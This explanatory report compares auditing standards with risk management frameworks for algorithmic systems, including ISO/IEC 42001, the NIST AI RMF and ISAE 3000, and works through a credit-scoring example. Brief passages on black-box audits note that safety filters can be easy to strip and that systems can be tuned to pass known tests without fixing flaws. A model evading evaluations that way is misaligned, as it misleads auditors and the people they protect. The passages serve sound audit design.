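# Auditing standards for algorithmic systems and how they differ from risk management frameworks

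## Audits, standards and risk management frameworks defined

Auditing standards for algorithmic systems are documents that let an independent party check a system, or the organisation behind it, against fixed criteria and state a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. An algorithmic system here means any software that turns data into scores, rankings, predictions, decisions or content, from a formula that sorts job applicants to a chatbot. Risk management frameworks instead help an organisation find, rate and treat the risks that its own systems create. The result is usually an internal decision, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a release.

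Suppose a bank wants to buy a credit-scoring system. The bank, its regulator and the loan applicants the system will score all want to know whether they can trust it. The maker answers that it manages the risks. That may well be true, but they cannot tell, because only the maker has the test results, the incident records and the minutes of the meeting where it accepted a risk as small enough.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It argues that a company's own statements draw on inside access but come with a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may be free of the conflict but often lack the access they need to judge. It adds that developers have only a limited ability to anticipate the external risks of what they build, so self-assessment can fall short even when everyone involved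 is honest. The argument concerns a handful of very large companies, but it applies just as well to the bank's supplier. An independent audit is meant to give an outsider enough inside access to reach a credible conclusion.

### The basic terms

A risk management framework is a structured process an organisation uses to identify, rate, treat and monitor its own risks. Standards writers use the word "framework" more narrowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the foundations and organisational arrangements for designing, running and improving risk management, according to the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. Finding and treating particular risks is then a separate "process". In AI policy, "framework" usually covers both the arrangements and the process, as in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National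 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it has that broader meaning below.

The standard definition of an audit comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary for this field published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17000 defines an audit as a process for obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020). The object can be a product, a service or an organisation's processes. A note adds that someone must define the requirements before the audit begins, so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

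Those requirements are the audit criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard for criteria than the general definition does. It defines them as verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly satisfy to be compliant, and each condition must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. For the credit-scoring system, one criterion might be that the maker compares approval rates across age groups every year and keeps the results. If the auditor asks for last year's results and learns that nobody produced any, that is a finding, in this case a nonconformity. The auditor reaches the audit conclusion after considering all the findings together.

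Assurance is the justified confidence that an independent examiner's conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves. Accountants have worked with the idea longest, and they define it by the people involved. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), which reproduces the Australian counterpart of the international standard ISAE 3000, describes a practitioner who gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". The maker of the credit-scoring system is the responsible party, and the bank is an intended user. An examination whose results only the maker sees may improve the system considerably, but it gives the bank no assurance.

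An audit also differs from a risk assessment in its output. Lam and colleagues argue that an external audit has to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act accordingly. A risk or impact assessment has an open-ended output, such as a prioritised list of risks. An engineer deciding what to fix next would find the list more useful than a pass or fail result, but a bank deciding whether to buy the system would have to interpret the list and would need to know which risks the maker had left off.

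Conformity assessment is any demonstration that specified requirements are met. It includes laboratory testing, inspection and auditing, and ISO/IEC note that the demonstration can have a negative outcome. If the outcome is positive, someone can issue a statement that the requirements are met. Certification is such a statement issued by a third party. The statement conveys assurance but does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

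Certification bodies carry out certification audits and issue the certificates. ISO does neither, according to its website, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another organisation that checked it against an ISO standard. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher authority that a certification body is competent and impartial and works consistently. That authority is usually the national accreditation body of the country where the certificate is issued. ISO's *How to become a certification body* says that accreditation is optional, so a certificate can be genuine even if nobody has vetted its issuer.

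### First, second and third parties

Conformity assessment has conventional terms for who did the checking. The table follows the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000 and applies them to the credit-scoring system.

| Type | Who carries it out | Example | Name for the resulting statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The organisation that provides the object, or that is itself the object | The maker tests its own system | Declaration |
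| Second-party | Someone with a user's interest in the object | The bank sends its own specialists to examine the system before buying | No standard term |
| Third-party | Someone independent of the provider and without a user's interest | A certification body examines the maker | Certification |

A consultant whom the maker hires to run its internal audits does first-party work, because the consultant acts on the maker's behalf and under its control. The numbers in labels such as "first-party" therefore do not simply separate insiders from outsiders, and they do not refer to the parties to a contract. A press release saying that "outside experts" reviewed a system does not establish which type of assessment took place. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, meaning freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, and an examiner can have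 one without the other.

The standards classify audits by regulators differently. ISO/IEC 17000 lists regulators that implement consumer protection law among its examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) count audits by government agencies and regulatory authorities as third-party. Both treat a regulator's audit as external, and the choice between them matters little as long as it is clear that a regulator did the audit.

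### "Shall" and "should"

Whether anyone can certify an organisation against a document depends largely on whether the document uses "shall" or "should". In the drafting rules for their own standards, ISO/IEC (2021) reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A requirement sets objectively verifiable criteria that an organisation must meet to claim conformity. A recommendation describes a choice that the drafters think particularly suitable, without excluding others. An organisation that considers a recommendation and does something else has not departed from the document, so an auditor has no nonconformity to report.

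The drafting rules also allow a "shall" requirement only if someone can verify it, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. A clause stating that a credit-scoring system shall be "sufficiently fair" would fail for the same reason. Drafters would have to name a measure of fairness and a threshold, or require something easier to observe, such as a documented test.

Under the ISO/IEC rules, a standard should preferably set measurable performance thresholds rather than prescribe a design. For example, a standard for tables should specify how stable and strong a table must be under load, rather than require four wooden legs, so that designers can find their own solution. ISO/IEC acknowledge that this approach can lead to long, complicated and costly testing. This is a large problem for algorithmic systems, because a system's error rate depends on the people it scores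 and can shift when they change. Management system standards avoid the problem by setting requirements for an organisation's policies and processes, which an auditor can check from records and interviews, rather than for the behaviour of a particular product.

Two ISO documents show the difference between guidance and requirements. ISO 31000 gives general guidelines on risk management, and ISO (2018) state that organisations can compare their practices with it but cannot use it for certification. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI within an organisation and, as ISO (2023) describe it, "specifies requirements", so certification bodies can audit against it. Readers could easily mistake the two for the same sort of document because their subject matter overlaps heavily, and ISO/IEC 42001 also covers risk assessment and treatment.

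An organisation can still turn guidance into audit criteria by writing it into its own policies and processes, which ISO includes among the possible criteria. If the maker of the credit-scoring system adopts ISO 31000 and writes into its internal policy that a risk committee shall review every new model before release, an auditor can check whether those reviews took place. The audit would show whether the maker follows its own rule, but not whether the rule is good or the committee's judgement sound.

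The word "shall" in a standard binds only those who have accepted the standard or who are required to follow it by legislation or a contract that refers to it. For example, the bank could make certification a condition of purchase.

### Three meanings of "audit standard"

ISO/IEC defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The phrase "audit standard" can refer to three different things, and in discussions of AI auditing it is often unclear which is meant.

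"Auditing standard" can mean a standard that auditors audit against, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for AI management systems. It can also mean a standard for how to conduct an audit, such as ISO 19011, which gives guidelines on planning, evidence, reporting and follow-up for audits of any kind of management system. Or it can mean a standard for who may audit, such as ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025).

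A field can have one of these without the others. Lam and colleagues surveyed the laws and bills that called for AI audits and found that most offered little guidance on auditors' qualifications, independence or quality control, and that procedures remained largely unstandardised. Two auditors could therefore apply the same criteria to the same system, use different methods and reach different results, with no agreed basis for choosing between them. ISO/IEC 42006 has since narrowed this gap, but only for certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

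### The word "audit" in AI

People who study algorithmic systems have used "audit" for many activities besides the one defined above. Lam and colleagues attribute this to other fields' already flexible use of the word, and they describe a range of practices. At one end, journalists and civil society groups probe systems without direct access to them. Journalists tend to call this work "investigations" or "analyses", but researchers cite the results as exemplary audits. In between, teams inside companies evaluate systems before release, and outside teams carry out "collaborative audits" with the company's help but without safeguards against conflicts of interest. At the other end, outside parties with both access and such safeguards examine systems, often to establish compliance with a law or a standard.

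An outside investigation can expose a flaw that the company missed or chose not to disclose, and public pressure may then force the company to fix it. Outside investigators usually look for harm, so finding none is weak evidence that the system meets any particular requirement. An internal review can examine the system in much more depth, but mostly people inside the company read its findings.

Model evaluations add to the confusion because they are now the most familiar way of examining large AI models. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. In their terms, assessment covers both, and an audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment that a qualified party carries out to provide assurance that stated information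 is accurate or that applicable standards are met. A test of how well a model can write malicious code is therefore an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor uses the score as evidence, for instance to check a company's claim that its model falls below a stated danger threshold.

Policy proposals do not use consistent terms either. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, describes recent proposals for independent audits of certain uses of AI, for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models, for a government body that would approve systems before release, and for outside assessors embedded within AI companies. It groups them all under "third-party AI assessment", although some involve fixed criteria and a published conclusion and others may involve neither.

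From here on, "audit" means a systematic, evidence-based examination against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion. An "independent" or "external" audit is done by an outside party with no conflicts of interest. An "internal audit" is done by staff or contractors who report within the organisation but separately from the team that built the system. Journalists' tests from outside count as investigations, and measurements of a model's abilities count as evaluations, regardless of what they were originally called. An auditor may use either as evidence.

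## How a risk management framework works

The maker of the credit-scoring system has to deal with the system's risks whether or not anyone audits it. A risk management framework organizes that work. The maker ends up with a risk register, which is a running list of risks with their ratings, treatments and owners. Some risk remains, which a manager has agreed to accept.

### The steps and the risk register

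Most frameworks share the same basic steps under different names. The table lists each step's inputs and outputs, along with the nearest of the four functions in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

| Step | Inputs | Outputs | NIST function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context | The system's purpose and users, the law, business goals | A written scope, rating scales and a risk tolerance | Govern, Map |
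| Identify risks | The scope, past incidents, test results, outside feedback | A list of possible harmful events with causes and consequences | Map |
| Rate the risks | The list, evidence on how often and how badly things go wrong | A likelihood and severity for each risk, and an order of priority | Map, Measure |
| Choose treatments | The ranked list, the budget, available safeguards | A treatment plan, and a residual risk for someone to accept or refuse | Manage |
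| Monitor | Live performance, complaints, incidents | Changed ratings and new entries | Measure, Manage |
| Review | The register and the incident record | Revised scales, tolerance or procedures | Govern |

Suppose the maker intends the system for personal loans. The maker rates each risk's likelihood and severity on five-point scales, multiplies the two ratings, and decides that any risk scoring 10 or more needs treatment. That cut-off reflects the maker's risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

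In testing, the maker's engineers find that the system gives applicants over 60 lower scores than younger applicants with the same repayment record. They trace the gap to training data that contains few older borrowers. They describe the cause, the event and the consequence in the risk register, because an entry that just said "bias" would be too vague to rate or fix. They rate likelihood and severity at 4 each and multiply the two for a score of 16.

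NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigating (reducing), transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The maker could avoid this risk by not selling the system for loans to people over 60. It could reduce it by collecting more data on older borrowers and retraining the model. It could transfer the financial part through insurance or a contract that makes the bank liable, although the applicants would still lose their loans. Or it could accept the risk and record why. The maker chooses retraining, repeats the test and lowers the likelihood to 2. The new score of 8 is the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, and the head of lending products signs for it.

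After a few months the register might look like this:

| Risk | Before | Treatment | After | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores for applicants over 60 with the same repayment record | 4 × 4 = 16 | Reduce: retrain on more older borrowers | 2 × 4 = 8 | Head of lending products |
| Theft of applicants' records | 3 × 5 = 15 | Reduce and transfer: encrypt the records, buy insurance | 1 × 5 = 5 | Head of security |
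| Customers use the system to screen tenants, which the maker never tested | 3 × 4 = 12 | Avoid: forbid and block this use | 1 × 4 = 4 | Head of sales |
| The credit-history feed fails for an afternoon | 4 × 1 = 4 | Accept | 4 × 1 = 4 | Operations manager |

The maker then has to keep the entries up to date. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in use, and that the data behind an AI system can change in ways that are hard to understand. A system that treated older applicants fairly in testing may stop doing so when the bank starts lending in a town with many retired people. If the gap reopens, the maker has to raise the rating and choose a treatment again. Managers also periodically review the process itself. They might find, for instance, that every team rates its own risks at 3 to avoid attention.

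Large companies keep many risk registers. Witte (2026), in the draft NIST guideline *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, explains how registers from lower levels of an organisation can feed into an enterprise risk profile, which senior leaders can use to weigh technology risks against the organisation's other risks. The readers of the registers and the profile are people inside the company.

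### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The document's core is the four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

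Govern concerns the organisation as a whole, including its policies, training and lines of responsibility. Under Govern 2.3, for example, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Map, Measure and Manage usually apply to a particular system. In Map, the organisation works out what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from evidence such as public incident reports and past uses of similar systems. In Measure, it tests and tracks what it has mapped, and under Measure 2.11 it evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. In Manage, it prioritises the risks and responds to them, and under Manage 1.4 it documents the residual risks to the system's buyers and end users.

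Although the actions are numbered, NIST writes that they "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a set order. Most users would set up governance first and then start mapping. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system. Under Manage 1.1, it revisits that decision once it has measurements to inform it.

NIST words the subcategories as outcomes, not commands. Measure 2.11 names no fairness metric, sample size or acceptable gap between age groups, so a maker could run one small test, file the results and claim to have achieved the outcome. Measure 2.6 comes closer to setting a pass mark. Under it, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. But NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law, regulation or sector guideline sets one,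 the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself.

The framework's firmest language concerns unacceptable risks. NIST's *Framing Risk*, an online excerpt from the framework, says that if severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Here too, the organisation judges whether its own system has reached that point.

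NIST adapts the framework through profiles, which apply its functions to a particular sector, technology or activity. An organisation can also write a "current profile" of what it does now and a "target profile" of what it wants to do, then plan how to close the gap. NIST released the best-known profile in July 2024. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, according to *NIST: Generative AI Profile*, a summary by a group that commented on it. The actions correspond to parts of the main framework, so NIST could address a new technology without rewriting the four functions.

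### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST reports in its online edition. The instruction affects an entire category, Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term many researchers reserve for systems far more capable than people. NIST appears to use it for AI in general, since its *Super intelligence* topic page dates from 2017 and is illustrated with icons for health, cars and manufacturing. The graphic for the new draft still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the finished edition while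 NIST collects comments.

NIST has also been adding related guidance. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft that applies its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. A company that follows NIST's guidance therefore needs to state which documents and versions it is using.

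### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 applies to any kind of risk in any organisation, from currency losses to factory fires. Its process closely matches the steps above. An organisation sets the scope, context and criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, and then treats them. It consults, monitors and keeps records throughout. NIST uses ISO 31000's definition of risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk".

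ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI. It follows that standard's structure and adds guidance where AI raises particular issues. Its annexes list common sources of risk and objectives an organisation might have for an AI system, such as fairness, privacy and robustness. They also relate the risk management process to the stages of a system's life. Like ISO 31000, it is guidance, so it is unsuitable for certification.

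The ISO documents and the NIST framework differ more in how they define risk than in the steps they set out. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are the organisation's objectives. If a maker has never adopted fairness as an objective, it may not count the wrongful rejection of an applicant as a risk. The list of objectives in ISO/IEC 23894 makes that omission less likely. NIST defines risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, and explicitly includes harm to individuals, communities and the planet. A maker using the NIST definition has less excuse for ignoring harm to the applicant, but still decides how much weight to give it.

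### Likelihood, severity and the faults of risk matrices

An organisation with good data can rate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of the loss, which gives the expected loss. A 10% yearly chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Organisations rarely have such data for a new AI system, so many instead use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a score or a colour. The maker's register uses a five-by-five matrix.

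A matrix is quick, requires no statistics and gets engineers, lawyers and managers to discuss the same list. However, the scores look more exact than they are.

The ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying ordinal ratings can produce a ranking that depends on which numbers are used as labels. In the maker's register, the age gap scored 16 and the theft of records 15. Suppose the maker had instead labelled its five levels of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order. The age gap would then score 4 × 8 = 32 and the theft 3 × 16 = 48, which reverses their ranking even though the risks themselves are the same.

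Broad categories cause a separate problem. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means a yearly chance of 1% to 10%, and 3 means 10% to 50%. A severity of 3 means a loss of $100,000 to $1 million, and 4 means $1 million to $10 million. Now compare two risks:

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | $110,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $12,100 |
| B | 9% | $9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $810,000 |

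The matrix ranks A first, but the expected loss from B is about 67 times as large. A company that worked down the list by score would spend money on the smaller risk first.

A single score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm. Discrimination against older applicants, a data theft and a lost sales contract harm different people in different ways, but two of them could easily both score 8. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin about the draft guideline on technology risk, recommends expressing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. This helps the company budget, but those terms describe only its own losses, and a rejected applicant who never complains may cost it nothing.

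Unknown risks are also hard to place in a standard risk matrix. It has no cell for "we don't know", so a team under time pressure may enter a middle score such as 3. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that it is high or low. Under NIST's Measure 1.1, an organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure.

NIST has organisations prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, but it does not require a matrix, and it warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements. A matrix is probably good enough for separating obviously serious risks from trivial ones, but the maker uses it to decide that a risk scoring 9 is acceptable and one scoring 10 is not, and it is a poor basis for that decision. Estimating probabilities and losses as ranges would avoid the problems with labels and categories, but the maker would have to find evidence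 for the ranges.

### What it means to "follow" the NIST framework

There is no official certificate for the NIST framework, as CompliancePoint's *NIST AI RMF 101*, a guide by a consultancy, points out.

NIST designed its AI Risk Management Framework as a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of a set of uniform requirements, and organisations can select the categories and subcategories that suit their needs and resources. One company could work through all 72 subcategories while another picked ten, and both could say that they use the framework. A certification body would have no agreed basis for failing either of them. A consultancy can still sell a review "against the NIST framework", but somebody must first choose the subcategories and set the pass marks, and the result depends heavily on those choices.

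"NIST-certified" is therefore false, and "NIST-compliant" suggests a test that does not exist. "We follow the NIST framework" can be honest, but it tells a buyer little. The maker of the credit-scoring system would do better to state that it applied version 1.0 to this product, list the subcategories it adopted and those it left out, and publish its risk tolerance and which body approved it. It could also give the bank the residual risks it documented under Manage 1.4. The bank could then judge whether those risks are acceptable for its own customers, and an auditor could check the maker's account.

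Even a complete and truthful account would not show that the system is safe. When NIST published the framework, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. It described the benefits to users as expected rather than measured.

### Flexibility and who sets the threshold

The open-endedness that rules out a certificate also helps an organisation deal with new risks, because fixed criteria can cover only problems that their writers foresaw. Under Measure 3.1 an organisation keeps looking for unanticipated risks, and under Manage 2.3 it follows procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk. An engineer who notices a new kind of failure can enter it in the register the same day, without waiting for a standards committee to define it.

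Risk also depends on how a system is used. NIST points out that the developer of a pre-trained model and the company that deploys it may see different risks, and that the deployer may not realise its particular use creates new ones. The same language model might draft marketing emails for one customer and summarise medical records for another, so a single error threshold would be too strict for the emails or too lax for the records. Each incident also gives an organisation better evidence for its next risk rating.

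The main weakness of a risk management framework is that the organisation deciding how much risk is acceptable usually also pays for reducing it. NIST defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear risk, but it also notes that residual risk directly affects end users and other people. For example, a credit-scoring company sets the tolerance, while loan applicants bear much of the risk.

Suppose retraining the model would cost the maker $400,000. Without retraining, the expected losses are $150,000 for the maker, through complaints and cancelled contracts, and $2 million for older applicants, who would pay higher interest elsewhere. If the maker rates severity by the effect on its own business, it can honestly conclude that accepting the risk saves $250,000. Retraining is clearly worth the money once the applicants' losses are counted too.

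The maker also controls the scales, the ratings and the cut-off, so it can classify a risk as acceptable by changing any of them. A product manager facing an imminent launch might sincerely come to believe that a risk's likelihood should be rated 2 instead of 3.

NIST limits organisations' discretion somewhat by saying they should follow existing law on risk tolerance, collect feedback from outside the development team and give affected communities a way to report problems. Measure 1.3 involves internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors" in regular assessments, so colleagues from another department are enough. It also has organisations consult users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company's own risk tolerance also determines how much it hears from people who might object.

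The UK's 2026 risk management toolkit for AI in the public sector leaves a similar gap. It includes testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) find in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that it does not specify how independent those people must be.

NIST states that using its framework alone will not provide the appropriate incentives, and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior leaders. That is a reasonable answer for a company with committed leaders, but it does little for a loan applicant dealing with a company that lacks them. Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes risk management compulsory for high-risk systems, but this alone does not settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. The same question arises with the safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves, where the people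 exposed to the residual risk may include much of the public.

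## How an audit against a standard works

A bank has read the risk register kept by the maker of a credit-scoring system but still cannot tell whether the system treats applicants over 60 as well as the maker believes, so it asks for an independent audit. The auditor agrees on the scope and criteria with the maker, collects and tests evidence, judges which failings matter, forms a conclusion and reports it.

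Lam and colleagues describe such an engagement for algorithmic systems, which they call a "criterion audit". They define it as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other normative framework, based on standardised, public criteria. Its only aim is to measure compliance or provide assurance against that framework. The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and they publish at least part of the results. The training requirement was largely an aspiration in 2024, when Lam and colleagues reported that auditors learned mostly on the job. All six authors worked for a for-profit company that had used this audit framework on hiring tools since 2022, so they had practical experience but also an interest in its adoption.

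The accountants' counterpart is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a general standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on sustainability reports, a company's compliance with a law, and anything else except historical financial information. Accountants call this work an "assurance engagement" and reserve "audit" for financial statements, but it is effectively an independent audit. Other professionals may also use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

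### Agreeing the scope

An engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. Here the maker is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner and the bank is the intended user. The maker also commissions and pays the auditor, which creates problems of its own. Loan applicants could also count as intended users, but when a report may have many readers with different interests, the IAASB lets the auditor limit the intended users to major stakeholders who share significant interests.

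In the criterion audit, the auditor starts with a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and how it has been tested. The parties might agree to limit the audit to version 3.2 of the system, for personal loans only, as tested on applications from 2025. A narrow scope makes the work manageable, but it also lets the maker submit its best product and withhold the others. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor considers what the client wants to leave out and why.

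Unless a law requires the work, an auditor following ISAE 3000 does not accept it as an assurance engagement if the criteria are unsuitable, the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available, or the client restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion.

### From "the system is fair" to a criterion

Suppose the maker's published principles include "the system is fair". One auditor might compare approval rates between age groups, another might compare error rates, and another might ask whether rejected applicants can appeal. All three could work carefully and still disagree about the result. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria for this reason.

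The auditor, the maker and the bank could replace part of the principle with this:

> The test set is all personal-loan applications from 2025. Among applicants with no missed payment in the previous 24 months, the approval rate for those aged 60 and over shall be no more than 5 percentage points below the rate for those under 60. An application counts as approved if it scores 600 or more.

The maker reports that the system approved 3,320 of 4,000 older applicants (83%) and 17,400 of 20,000 younger ones (87%). The gap is 4 points, so the system passes.

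The criterion as written applies only to the gap in the test set. If the bank wants to know about future applicants, the 2025 figures are only a sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.7 to 5.3 points, so the true gap could be over the limit. A stricter version would require the upper end of the interval to stay below 5 points, and the same system would fail it.

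Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria have five characteristics. The rewritten criterion meets them much better than "the system is fair" does, but it may still fall short on each.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible weakness in the age criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps intended users decide | The bank may plan to use a cut-off other than 600 |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing likely to affect those decisions | It ignores interest rates, applicants with a missed payment, and groups defined by anything but age |
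| Reliability | Different auditors would get reasonably consistent results | They need the same rule for what counts as a missed payment |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The maker may have proposed 5 points because it already knew the gap was 4 |
| Understandability | Intended users can understand the result | A reader may take a pass to mean that the system is fair in general |

Completeness is usually the hardest quality to achieve with a single number, so auditors use sets of criteria. Lam and colleagues derived 14 from New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Eight concern the statistical analysis, including the disclosure of impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates. Three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The law explicitly required only the statistical analysis, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot judge its rigour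 without knowing who was accountable for it and which risks they had considered. In their example, a hiring tool lists candidates over several pages, and those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. An auditor who knew this from the risk assessment would check whether the chosen statistic captured it.

These criteria make the maker's risk management part of the audit evidence. They are also the least precise of the 14. One requires the risk assessment to show "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", so the result depends largely on what the auditor considers appropriate.

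Lam and colleagues want the criteria for a criterion audit to be public, whereas ISAE 3000 requires only that the intended users have them. Under ISAE 3000, the bank could therefore rely on criteria in a private contract that no loan applicant reads.

### Collecting and testing evidence

The auditor can test the system directly, which Lam and colleagues call "direct assessment", or verify the maker's tests, which they call "indirect verification". These approaches correspond loosely to what accountants call direct and attestation engagements.

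Lam and colleagues built their own procedure on indirect verification. The maker submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion and asks for whatever is missing. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true, for example by looking through communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. This is cheaper when a company has dozens of algorithms and an internal audit team. Lam and colleagues also argue that auditors who run their own tests may be too close to those tests to judge how rigorous they were, but they concede that direct assessment is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

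An auditor can combine the two, and ISAE 3000 lists procedures that suit either. For the age criterion, the auditor might inspect the test report, ask the engineers how they assembled the test set, recalculate both approval rates from the raw scores, and rerun version 3.2 on the same applications. The auditor might also ask the lender that supplied the applications to confirm how many it sent.

Suppose the lender replies that it sent 24,400 qualifying applications, 400 more than the maker's test set contains. The missing 400 came on paper from people over 60, and an engineer had dropped them because the scans were hard to read. When the auditor adds them to the test set, the system approves 180 of them. The approval rate for older applicants falls to 3,500 out of 4,400, or 79.5%, and the gap grows to 7.5 points. An auditor who had only repeated the maker's calculation would have found the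 same 4-point gap as the maker.

The example fits the IAASB's rules of thumb for reliable evidence. Evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, direct observation is better than inference, and a record made at the time is better than a later recollection. Internal records are more reliable if the controls over them work. Collecting more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. The auditor also asks the maker to state in writing that it has handed over everything relevant, but this statement only supports the other evidence and does not replace it.

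Few auditors know both assurance methods and machine learning well, so many will need outside specialists. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor checks a specialist's competence and objectivity and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the provisions on using external experts in its standards, including ISAE 3000, and the changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

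### What access permits

What an auditor can test depends on what the maker opens up. The table applies the main types of access to the credit-scoring system.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone ("black-box") | Submit the same application with the age changed and compare the scores | Failures on inputs the auditor did not think to try |
| Model internals ("white-box") | Trace which inputs drive a score, search systematically for failures, retrain the model to see how it changes | Why the maker built it this way, and what data it left out |
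| Documents, code and data ("outside-the-box") | Find that the training data contains few older borrowers, read the results of internal tests | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Learn why an engineer dropped 400 applications | Whatever staff forget or conceal |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a system is not enough to audit it rigorously. A system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor picks. The auditor also cannot examine components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell from queries alone whether the model itself is safe or a filter blocked the answer, and the filter may be easy to remove. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.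 A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Access to a model's internals lets auditors use stronger methods. They can search for failures efficiently using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find harmful abilities that ordinary queries do not bring out. "Grey-box" access gives auditors more than queries alone but less than full access, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

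Developers may refuse to give auditors direct access because they could lose their main asset if the model were copied. While lobbying over the EU AI Act in 2021, Google also argued that there would always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. To address the risk of leaks, they propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines without being able to copy the model, or having them work in secure rooms under legal obligations.

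*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Queries yield concrete evidence of what a particular system does, rather than a description of it like the one documents provide. They work on any type of model and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That seems too strong, since the auditor may be querying a different version from the one customers use, and the developer may have tuned the system to the test.

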